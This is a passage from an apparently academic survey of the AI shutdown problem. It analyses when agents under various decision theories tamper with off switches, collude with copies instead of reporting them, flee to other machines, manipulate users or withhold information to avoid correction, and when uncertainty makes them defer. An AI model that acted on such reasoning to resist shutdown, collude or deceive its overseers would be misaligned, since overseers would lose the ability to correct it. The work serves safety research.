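In the shutdown case, resisting is the better rule whenever the overseer's accuracy is above 60%, and more accurate forecasts strengthen the incentive to resist. The overseer can remove this incentive by ignoring the forecast and pressing whenever shutdown is needed, because resisting then prevents no presses and loses 5 each time the overseer presses. Ignoring the forecast only some of the time may not be enough. If the overseer ignores it in a fraction w of cases and follows it in the rest, the FDT agent still resists until w reaches about 0.66.

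### Copies, fugitives and honest letters

Copies create a similar link between an agent's act and events that the act doesn't cause. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several safety proposals use AI systems to police one another, and rely on the assumption that each system will find it best to expose the others. Some decision theories undermine that assumption.

Suppose two copies of an agent have both tampered with their off switches, and each can report the other. Avoiding shutdown is worth 10, and a report earns a reward of 1. If both stay silent, each gets 10. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 11 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent reports because this adds 1 whatever the other copy does. EDT and FDT agents expect the other copy to make the same choice, so they compare 10 for silence with 1 for reporting and stay silent. The same reasoning can let question-answering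 systems coordinate across episodes.

Prediction can also make a CDT agent's choice unstable. Suppose an overseer perfectly predicts which of two machines a fugitive agent will be running on, and arranges to shut down that machine. Survival adds 10 to the agent's utility and moving subtracts 1. EDT and FDT agents recognize that they will be shut down on either machine, so they don't move. A CDT agent treats the overseer's arrangement as fixed, so if it expects to stay, it concludes that moving is safer, and if it expects to move, it concludes that staying is safer. Fusco discusses this pattern, called *decision dependence*, in which the agent's beliefs about its own choice change the causal expected utility of its options.

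One proposed solution is for the agent to settle on probabilities that make it indifferent between staying and moving. If it stays with probability x, staying is worth 10(1 − x) and moving is worth 10x − 1. These are equal at x = 0.55, so the agent tries to escape 45% of the time and always fails.

EDT agents have their own weakness. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) includes a problem called evidential blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of it. In a shutdown variant, an honest saboteur who predicts perfectly knows whether the overseer will press the off switch tonight. The saboteur sends the agent a letter only if either no press is coming and the agent will respond by disabling a safety log, or a press is coming and the agent will leave the log alone. The log doesn't affect whether the overseer presses the switch. Disabling the log lowers the agent's utility by 1,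 and a press lowers it by 10.

Once the letter has arrived, disabling the log would prove that no press is coming. The EDT agent therefore expects −1 if it disables the log and −10 if it doesn't, so it disables the log. The CDT agent leaves the log alone because disabling it wouldn't affect the press. The FDT agent also leaves it alone, because its rule affects only whether it receives the letter.

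MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories, since evidential, causal and functional reasoning can each be updateless or not. The table extends their comparison to the shutdown cases, with choices that work against the overseer in bold.

| Theory | Scheduled shutdown | Deployment screening | Press only if the overseer expects compliance | Copies that can report each other | Saboteur's letter |
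|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Leaves switch | **Resists** | Complies | **Stays silent** | **Disables log** |
| CDT | **Tampers** | **Resists** | Complies | Reports | Leaves log |
| Updating version of FDT | Leaves switch | **Resists** | Complies | **Stays silent** | Leaves log |
| Updateless EDT | Leaves switch | Complies | **Resists** | **Stays silent** | Leaves log |
| Updateless CDT | Leaves switch | Complies | **Resists** | Reports | Leaves log |
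| FDT | Leaves switch | Complies | **Resists** | **Stays silent** | Leaves log |

Every row has at least one choice in bold, so no theory is safe by itself. The theories can't be ranked by counting their bold choices, because a different set of cases would give different totals. Updatelessness makes an agent comply after deployment, but it also makes the agent resist when the overseer's decision to press the switch depends on whether it expects compliance. The overseer can't get the compliance without the resistance by choosing a theory, but it can avoid basing its decision on expected compliance.

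The row for updateless CDT applies when the overseer inspects the agent's own rule. If the overseer tests a separate copy instead, the agent regards the copy's behaviour as fixed, because changing its own rule would not physically affect the copy, so it makes the same choices as an ordinary CDT agent.

### Commitment before the forecast

If the overseer presses the off switch only when it expects compliance, the CDT agent complies, but this is reassuring only if the agent had no chance to act earlier. Changing the agent's code before the overseer makes its forecast would change the forecast. Becoming an agent that fights is worth 9.85 and remaining one that complies is worth 0.1, so a CDT agent would give up as much as 9.75 to make the change. For the same reason, it would give up as much as 9.76 before the deployment screening to become an agent that complies.

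Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent should, if it can, stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. They regard this as a defect in CDT, although some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency over time. The agent may therefore no longer be using its original theory when the overseer presses the switch. It could also commit itself without rewriting its code, for instance by starting a subagent that will fight on its behalf. In the three-step model, a commitment the overseer can see is a first act that lowers the chance of a press.

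Commitment also affects whether an FDT agent would treat a shutdown request as a threat. Refusing blackmail works because the blackmailer acts only if she expects payment. An overseer that presses the off-switch because the agent is malfunctioning will press it whether or not it expects the agent to resist, so refusing gains the agent nothing. A designer who worries about FDT agents therefore has reason to set the conditions for pressing the switch in advance and to make them independent of how the agent is expected to respond. This is hard to do credibly if the agent might resist successfully.

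When a design contains several agents, those agents can threaten each other. *A shutdown problem proposal* discusses a design in which each component agent holds a veto. A commenter objected that each component could demand a proportional share of the benefits and threaten to veto everything unless it got one. Whether the threat works depends on how the other components would respond, so giving every component a veto may turn a shutdown problem into a bargaining problem.

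### Objections to functional decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an FDT agent chooses a painful death to save $100. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying that she put the bomb on the left because she predicted that the agent would go right. The FDT agent goes left, because an agent whose rule is to go left almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing. MacAskill objects that an agent that knows exactly what each option leads to should take the better one.

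The FDT agent that fights a mistaken press is making the same kind of choice. It accepts a certain loss of 5 to follow a rule that would have helped it only in situations that didn't arise. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such results because agents with these rules rarely face the bad situation and do better on average. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse between firmly held intuitions and suggests treating the theory as one about commitment. An irrational agent can still fight a press, so the analyst can leave open who is right about rationality. The analysis does require the theory to give a definite answer, though, and several objections cast doubt on whether it does.

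MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone was from. On the most natural reading of FDT, an FDT agent ignores this link because it is only a statistical correlation. The overseer that schedules shutdowns might similarly forecast tampering from the agent's size or the company that trained it. An FDT agent would then reason like a CDT agent and tamper. Whether an FDT agent tampers therefore depends on how the overseer forecasts as well as on how often the overseer is right.

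There is also no clear line between forecasting from statistics and forecasting by simulation. An overseer might start with crude statistics, add more detail about the agent's training, and end with a full simulation. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent would have to switch choices at some point in this process, even though each change was tiny. He also doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two do the same calculation depends on what the sign means in the foreign country. He concludes that FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note" until someone gives an account of the dependence it relies on.

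Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises a related difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). To evaluate an option, an FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the supposition would imply that every outcome both happens and doesn't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited because a mathematician doesn't yet know which side is false, whereas an FDT agent needs definite consequences from a supposition that it may know to be false. Levinstein and Soares later presented FDT in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating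 Death in Damascus* (2020), which also relies on outcomes depending on a function's output.

Schwarz also objects that, when weighing a choice, an FDT agent supposes something about every user of FDT, not just itself. In his example, someone who would be miserable as a parent believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He has children anyway, because if FDT advised against it he would probably not exist. In a shutdown version of this case, an agent exists only because its predecessor, which used the same rule, resisted a press of its off switch for long enough to build it. If the agent values having existed, it may resist when its own off switch is pressed, even if complying would be better for it from then on.

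Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about instead of how it decides. A CDT agent that takes pride in never giving in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with its twin. The same approach works for shutdown, since a CDT agent that places a value of more than 4 on complying with a press will comply after deployment. But changing an agent's values can also make it worse, since one that places a value of more than 5 on defiance will fight a press that an ordinary CDT agent would have obeyed.

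MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which maximises E[U | D̃ = d̃], is probably an adequate substitute for FDT when analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. The analyst conditions on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it, so the calculation needs only observational data and no theory of logical causation. Updateless EDT produces the same numbers as FDT in the scheduled-shutdown, deployment and conditional-press cases. It is least reliable as a substitute when a rule and a forecast correlate only because both depend on something else, such as how the agent was trained. In the version where the overseer forecasts from the agent's size or maker, updateless EDT may imply that the agent leaves the switch alone, while FDT on MacAskill's reading implies that it tampers. An analyst who uses updateless EDT therefore has to find out how the overseer makes its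 forecasts.

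## Reading shutdown incentives off a causal diagram

The calculations so far needed a probability and a payoff for every case. An analyst often has neither, but may still know which variables affect which others, and that is enough to rule out some incentives.

### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Rectangles stand for the agent's decisions, octagons or diamonds for the utilities it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The arrows must not form a loop.

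Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build every shutdown problem around one chain:

first decision (D₁) → request (H) → second decision (D₂) → shutdown (S) → human utility (U)

H = 0 means the overseer asks for shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and all its subagents have shut down. D₂ and S are separate nodes because an agent may decide to shut down but fail to do so, for example if its first decision started a subagent that ignores the button. If the overseer can pull the plug, the diagram also has an arrow directly from H to S.

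U is the overseer's utility, where 0 is a neutral outcome. The agent may be maximising something else, so the analyst also needs a node R for the agent's objective. The agent's incentives depend on the paths that lead to R.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that aims to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The user either values the conversation (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her (M). If it leaves her alone, she asks for shutdown (H) exactly when she doesn't value the conversation, and if it manipulates her, she does the reverse. The chatbot sees her request and chooses whether to continue (O), which determines whether it shuts down (S). The user's utility (U) from continuing is 1 if she values the conversation and −1 if she doesn't, and her utility from shutdown is 0 either way. The arrows are M → H, L → H, H → O, O → S, S →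 U and L → U. There is also an arrow S → R, because the chatbot's reward (R) depends only on whether the conversation continues.

### Three tests

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give tests for several incentives in diagrams with one decision, D. Three of them matter here.

| Incentive | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive on X | The influence of D on X makes a difference to the agent's utility | A directed path runs from D through X to a utility node |
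| Response incentive on X | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | A directed path runs from X to D after the analyst deletes the arrows from uninformative observations |
| Value of information for X | The agent could do better if it observed X before deciding | With an arrow X → D added, X could tell the agent something new about a utility that D affects |

A designer usually wants the agent to have a response incentive on the shutdown request at the second decision, but no control incentive on it at the first. Value of information differs from both incentives because it applies to variables the agent can't yet see, and never to those downstream of the decision.

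A control incentive is formally defined with a counterfactual. Let R(X_d) be the agent's utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the actual decision. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of R(X_d) differs from that of R, given what the agent has observed. If no path runs from D through X to R, then either D can't affect X or X can't affect R, so the substitution doesn't change the utility. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a case with a control incentive, in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. Checking for a path therefore rules out a control incentive in every case where the diagram alone is enough to do so.

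The other two tests require the analyst to know whether an observation is informative. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a procedure for checking this by hand:

1. Mark the decision and everything the agent observes, except X.
2. Follow the arrows forwards from the decision to a utility node.
3. From there, try to reach X by moving backwards along the arrows, switching to forwards at any point. Do not pass through a marked node. On reaching one while moving forwards, switch to moving backwards.

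If X is within reach, observing it could help the agent.

### Where manipulation and disobedience enter

At the chatbot's second decision, the analyst marks O and moves back from R to S. The only route from S to the request passes through O, which blocks it. The request is therefore uninformative, and the chatbot has no response incentive on it. This means the chatbot may disobey, because at least one optimal policy ignores the request. In this example every optimal policy ignores it, because the chatbot gets the most conversation by always continuing.

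The first decision is harder to analyse because the tests allow for only one decision. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, shows that an analyst can test each decision separately, treating the others as ordinary nodes. If a test rules out an incentive, no policy at the other decisions can create it. For the chatbot, the path M → H → O → S → R runs through the request, so the test can't rule out an incentive to manipulate the user.

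Whether the chatbot has this reason depends on what it will do later. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. An agent has a reason to control the second dial only if it has set the first to 9. Similarly, a chatbot that will ignore the request has no reason to influence it, but one that will obey may have a reason. The table gives the results if 30% of users value the conversation.

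| Policy | Conversations that continue | Users' expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | 30% | 0.3 |
| Leave the user alone and ignore the request | 100% | −0.4 |
| Manipulate the user and obey | 70% | −0.7 |
| Manipulate the user and do the opposite of what she asks | 30% | 0.3 |

By default, the chatbot ignores requests. If a designer forces it to obey, it manipulates users instead. This leaves them worse off than before, because the chatbot now keeps users who want to leave and drops those who want to stay.

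Giving the chatbot the users' own utility as its objective changes the first result. The analyst can now trace a path back from U to L and forwards to H, so the request is informative and a response incentive is possible. But the path from M through H to U remains. It matters because, as the last row of the table shows, a chatbot that manipulates its users and then reverses their requests scores as well as one that leaves them alone and obeys.

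A designer can also remove the control incentive by cutting the path, as path-specific objectives do. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a myopic training method. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has control incentives only over the state and rewards of its current step. If pressing the off switch affects only later steps, a MONA agent has no control incentive over the press.

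An agent without a control incentive may still influence the request as a side effect. A chatbot with no such incentive, for example, could be so absorbing that the user forgets to make the request. Carey calls the tendency to have such side effects an *impact incentive*, and defines it by how far a variable moves from its value under a baseline policy. An impact incentive is possible whenever both the variable and a utility node are downstream of the decision, even if no path connects the two.

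### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt ask what a policy must do to be safe, whatever the agent's reasons for following it. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If something sets the request to "shut down", the agent and its subagents shut down.
- *Vigilance*: the overseer requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutdown. The policy must ensure this with probability 1. She may also make requests that she doesn't need to make.
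- *Caution*: E[U under do(S = 0)] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave the overseer below the neutral level on average.

The table of chatbot policies shows why the first two are necessary. One policy doesn't manipulate users, so they stay vigilant, but it disobeys them. Another obeys users but manipulates them, so they stop being vigilant. Both have negative expected utility for users.

Caution closes a different loophole, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's power supply and runs it badly, so that continuing is worth −50 and shutting down is worth −100. A vigilant overseer doesn't ask for shutdown, because shutdown would make things worse. The agent can therefore be obedient and still leave her with an outcome worth −50.

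Together, the three conditions guarantee that a policy is *beneficial*, meaning the overseer's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides the overseer's possible situations into cases according to what she knows.

1. Where continuing looks worse than shutdown, vigilance means that she asks for shutdown and obedience means that she gets it. The result is as good as shutdown, because it is shutdown.
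2. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as shutdown.
3. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutdown overall, and by caution shutdown is worth at least 0.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because vigilance depends on what the overseer knows. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, continuing is worth 10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, and the agent hides which case applies. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the overseer counts as vigilant even if she never asks for shutdown. If she could recognise the bad cases, she would stop the agent in time and get 9 on average. In cases like this, Carey and Everitt's definition seems to let a cautious agent that ensures vigilance avoid shutdown by withholding information, although they write that it can't.

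Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions still allow other kinds of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate its overseer into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue was still worthwhile on balance. Corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it would forbid this. But an evaluator can check Carey and Everitt's conditions without knowing the agent's intentions or how it works inside.

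The conditions also don't forbid the agent to bring about its own shutdown, so they fit Thorstad's preferred version of the problem better than Thornley's. A policy of always provoking a shutdown request and then shutting down can meet all three conditions if the provocation does no net harm. A designer who has set the shutdown payoff too high therefore can't rely on finding the mistake by checking the conditions.

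### Non-obstruction

A beneficial policy may still leave the overseer without control. In 2020, Alexander Turner suggested testing whether the agent would still serve people if they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt call a policy *non-obstructive* for a given set of changes to the overseer's values and behaviour if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the set.

The chatbot that manipulates users and reverses their requests fails this test. It is good at working out what users want, and under the original values it gives them an expected utility of 0.3, the highest in the table. But if users came to want only that the chatbot obey them, their expected utility would fall to −1, while shutdown would still be worth 0.

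Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the overseer's vigilance. One direction follows from the earlier proof, since the policy remains obedient and the overseer remains vigilant after any such change. For the other, suppose a policy sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse. One can then choose values that attach a huge penalty to exactly those cases, so that the policy does worse than shutdown.

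This is why the conditions require certainty: even a rare lapse would be disastrous under some set of values. An overseer with a narrower range of plausible values might accept a small probability of failure, but the theorem gives no threshold. The equivalence doesn't depend on caution because the comparison is with shutdown itself. The agent that runs the hospital's power supply can therefore be non-obstructive.

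### Constrained optimisation

The three conditions suggest a way of choosing a policy directly. Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the agent's expected reward, E[R], over the policies that satisfy all three:

- P(the overseer is vigilant) = 1
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- E[U under do(S = 0)] ≥ 0

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. For the chatbot, the obedience constraint rules out the policies that ignore or reverse the request, and the vigilance constraint rules out the one that manipulates users and obeys. The best remaining policy is to obey without manipulating users, even though the chatbot's objective is still to prolong the conversation.

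The first and third constraints are hard to apply because they contain U, the overseer's true utility. A designer who knew U could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for an off switch. But if the designer gets U wrong, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the designer believes that an unwanted conversation is worth 0.1 to the user, when it is worth −1. Under the designer's estimate, a manipulated user who fails to ask for shutdown has made no mistake, so the vigilance constraint no longer excludes manipulation. The chatbot then manipulates its users to keep 70% of conversations going, and they get a utility of −0.7.

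Carey and Everitt accept that the algorithm isn't a satisfactory solution as it stands, and list methods that might approximate the constraints without full knowledge of U. AI advisers could help keep the overseer vigilant by debating the merits of the agent's plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. None of these methods is proven to achieve the certainty the theorem requires.

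Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that controls an electricity network could be dangerous, and cutting the power to one that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing.

### What a diagram can miss

If the diagram is right, a missing path proves that there is no incentive, but finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible. In Carey and Everitt's version of the chatbot example, if half of users value the conversation, an obedient chatbot gains nothing from manipulation because it loses as many conversations as it saves. If only 30% value it, manipulation raises the share of conversations that continue by 40 percentage points. The diagram is the same in both cases, so an analyst who finds a path still has to calculate whether the incentive exists.

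The result also depends on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a system that learns to predict the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has a control incentive on the future states that affect its reward. If the analyst draws only the part that picks the highest prediction as the agent, the effect on those states becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the machine is the same and may do the same harm. A diagram of a chatbot that maximises a predicted score could therefore show no control incentive, even if the chatbot learned its predictions from conversations in which manipulation had worked.

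*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph. The paper adds that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. For a trained system, R is a hypothesis about what training produced.

The tests cover only the causal effects of the agent's decisions, so they suit a CDT agent better than an EDT or FDT agent. If the overseer presses the off switch only when she expects compliance, the diagram has no path from the agent's response back to the press, so it doesn't show the FDT agent's reason to resist. The analyst needs a mechanised graph to find that reason. Carey notes a similar gap when another player observes the agent's policy and responds to it, which could create incentives that the single-agent tests rule out.

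## Making the agent defer because it is uncertain

An agent that tries to serve its overseer but is unsure what she wants can learn about her wishes when she presses the off switch, while an agent with a fixed goal learns nothing from the press about what it should want. Thorstad relied on this difference when he argued that a shutdown request could make an agent prefer shutdown. A group at Berkeley that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already built a formal model of the idea.

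### The off-switch game

In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the agent is considering an act that would be worth U to the overseer. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- *Act* at once and bypass the overseer, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait*, which means telling the overseer its plan. She either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

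The agent receives the same payoff as the overseer, so the game is a case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). In CIRL, a human and an agent share a reward function that only the human knows, and the agent infers it from her behaviour. The designer doesn't have to set a separate payoff for shutdown, because shutdown is worth the same to the agent as it is to the overseer.

Theorem 1 covers a rational overseer, who lets the act go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than acting or switching off, because acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields whichever is larger. If the agent thinks U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both, since acting does worse whenever U is negative and switching off does worse whenever U is positive.

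For example, let the act be worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| Option | If the act is good (0.6) | If the act is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more to the agent than acting, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. This difference is the *value of information* in the overseer's decision.

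The result depends on the overseer using U to decide whether to press. If the switch were instead pressed at random, letting the act through with a fixed probability q regardless of U, waiting would be worth q times the expected value of U. That is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the results of Soares and colleagues, whose agent could at best be indifferent to a press.

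### Overseers who err and agents that are sure

Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting is now worth 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so the agent waits only if e is below 0.4.

The overseer error rate e that the agent will tolerate falls as the agent grows more confident. If the act is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The agent waits only if e is below 1 − p, so the overseer has to be wrong less often than the agent's own best guess. An agent that is 99% sure will bypass an overseer who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that is certain of U waits only for an overseer who never errs. They think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.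 But an agent that is wrongly certain will also bypass a competent adult.

People probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an overseer who lets the act go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact threshold when the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent waits when

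|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the agent waits if it expects the act to be worth between −10 and 10. If it learns enough to halve σ, the range shrinks to −2.5 to 2.5. An agent that learns quickly can therefore soon lose its reason to wait.

A designer could keep σ high by making the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the value of an agent that gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences, and found that it was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened the agent's incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

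The opposite mistake is to give the agent no measure of its own uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper by Benavoli and colleagues, proves that when the overseer is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utility. It warns against building agents on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. The group's later paper adds that training data can make people look less rational than they are. Developers often ask annotators to choose the better of two answers from a language model. An annotator who finds the two incomparable but has to choose may pick differently on different days, and the agent will treat this as error. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want agents that can represent incomparable options.

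The game also assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking and asks only once. Freedman and Gleave's 2022 post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to either assumption, or to the overseer's rationality, can produce agents that don't defer. In the example above, the agent will accept a loss of up to 4 to consult a perfect overseer, but only 0.5 if it is already 95% sure that the act is good. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an agent that nearly always defers may still avoid the worst outcomes.

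### Errors the agent doesn't know about

An agent can be uncertain about the overseer's values and still have a faulty model of them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a sign error. The overseer's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky act is worth 2 to her if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe act is worth 1 either way. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the agent value the risky act at 54 when θ is 1.

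The faulty agent doesn't know θ, but it prefers the risky act whatever θ is. If the overseer objects, the agent treats her objection as a mistake, because its model implies that she should want the risky act. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the overseer's expected utility by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no set of instructions gives her a positive expected utility. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

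The overseer does better if the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command. She can then ask for the safe act and shut down any agent that does something else, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal in a way that keeps the command from taking effect, it will do so. Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the agent also needs a reason to leave the module alone. Compensation payments are one attempt to provide that reason.

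Testing the model against the overseer's behaviour may not expose the fault. Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent follow orders for a trial period, then defer permanently if its model predicts the overseer's choices badly. Carey imagines a model that fails to distinguish shutting down from some other action but predicts the overseer's choices perfectly during the trial. Afterwards, the agent performs the other action whenever it should shut down.

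Carey and Everitt show that a wrong belief about how the overseer responds can be enough to make an agent manipulate her and then act against her wishes. In their example, the overseer wants one of three things and reports which. The agent believes that manipulating her would shift her report by one place, from the first option to the second and so on. If so, it can manipulate her, undo the shift and still deliver what she wants, which scores higher than obeying her without manipulation. But if manipulation doesn't change her report, the agent's correction makes every choice wrong, and its expected utility is −2/3. An agent that obeys her without manipulation gets 2/3 whether or not manipulation would have changed her report.

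They also prove a result that supports making the agent uncertain. It concerns a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and does shut down whenever the overseer's information favours it. If, whenever she asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the agent still thinks shutdown might be better, then it has to keep her vigilant and obey the requests she actually makes. The sign-error agent doesn't meet these conditions, because it never thinks shutdown might be better.

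### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The Arbital entry *updated deference* develops this into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply from MIRI, the organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to CHAI, Russell's research centre.

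In the running example, suppose the agent can disable the switch and study the overseer until it knows whether the act is good. It then acts only if the act is good, which is worth 6. Deferring to her is worth 6 − 10e, so studying her is better whenever doing so reduces the 6 by less than 10e. Even before it has learned her values, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it foresees that it will eventually know them and pursue them better than she can.

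The entry considers three repairs and finds a fault in each:

- The designer could make the agent believe that it can't learn the overseer's values by watching her. But then a press would tell it nothing either.
- The designer could make the agent believe that her behaviour is ambiguous, because it serves all the remaining candidate values fairly well. But the agent could then probably find something that serves all of them better.
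- The designer could give the agent uncertainty that no evidence resolves. The agent would then average over the candidates, and the average works like a fixed utility function. An agent torn between paperclips and staples might fill half the universe with each.

This approach depends on what the agent believes about the overseer's values after it has seen all the evidence. If those beliefs are accurate, she has little need to correct it, but otherwise it will resist correction like any agent with a fixed goal, and will also resist attempts to change its prior. The designer must therefore get the prior right, even though the off switch was meant to protect against such mistakes. This seems decisive against relying on uncertainty alone in a very capable agent. The objection is weaker for an agent that can't learn much about the overseer except by asking her, since disabling the switch would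 then gain it little.

The entry suggests a possible way out based on Death in Damascus, a decision problem with the same structure as the fugitive agent's choice between two machines. By analogy, an agent might believe that whatever it concludes about the overseer's values will be wrong, even after it takes this into account, in which case shutting down would be its best option. Nobody has shown that any decision theory supports this reasoning in a form designers could use.

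### Private information

Theorem 1 assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer whose interests it shares.

In one of their examples, the overseer wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that works on one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

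| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, an overseer with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. An overseer with version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most the pair can get.

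Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't. The agent never needs to defer if the overseer knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant where the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the agent always defers if the overseer can see only the first digit, and the payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid just the worst case, but only if the agent defers less often.

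Letting the agent communicate has similarly mixed effects. If the agent can report everything it has observed, it can always defer. But a channel that allows only a few messages can make it defer less, even though the channel never lowers the best available payoff. This happens because waiting also gives the overseer information. In the file example, an overseer who knows the agent's policy can infer from its request that the code is modern.

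If the overseer doesn't draw such inferences, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the agent could gain by keeping her less informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like these arise in practice. They add that bypassing the overseer may be harmful even when it maximises the shared payoff, because that payoff may omit some of what she cares about.

### Agents that refuse free information

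Theorem 1 resembles a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, under which an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out how much Good assumed. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditioning, and the information must not change its options or its utilities. Neth describes three kinds of agent that may turn free information down:

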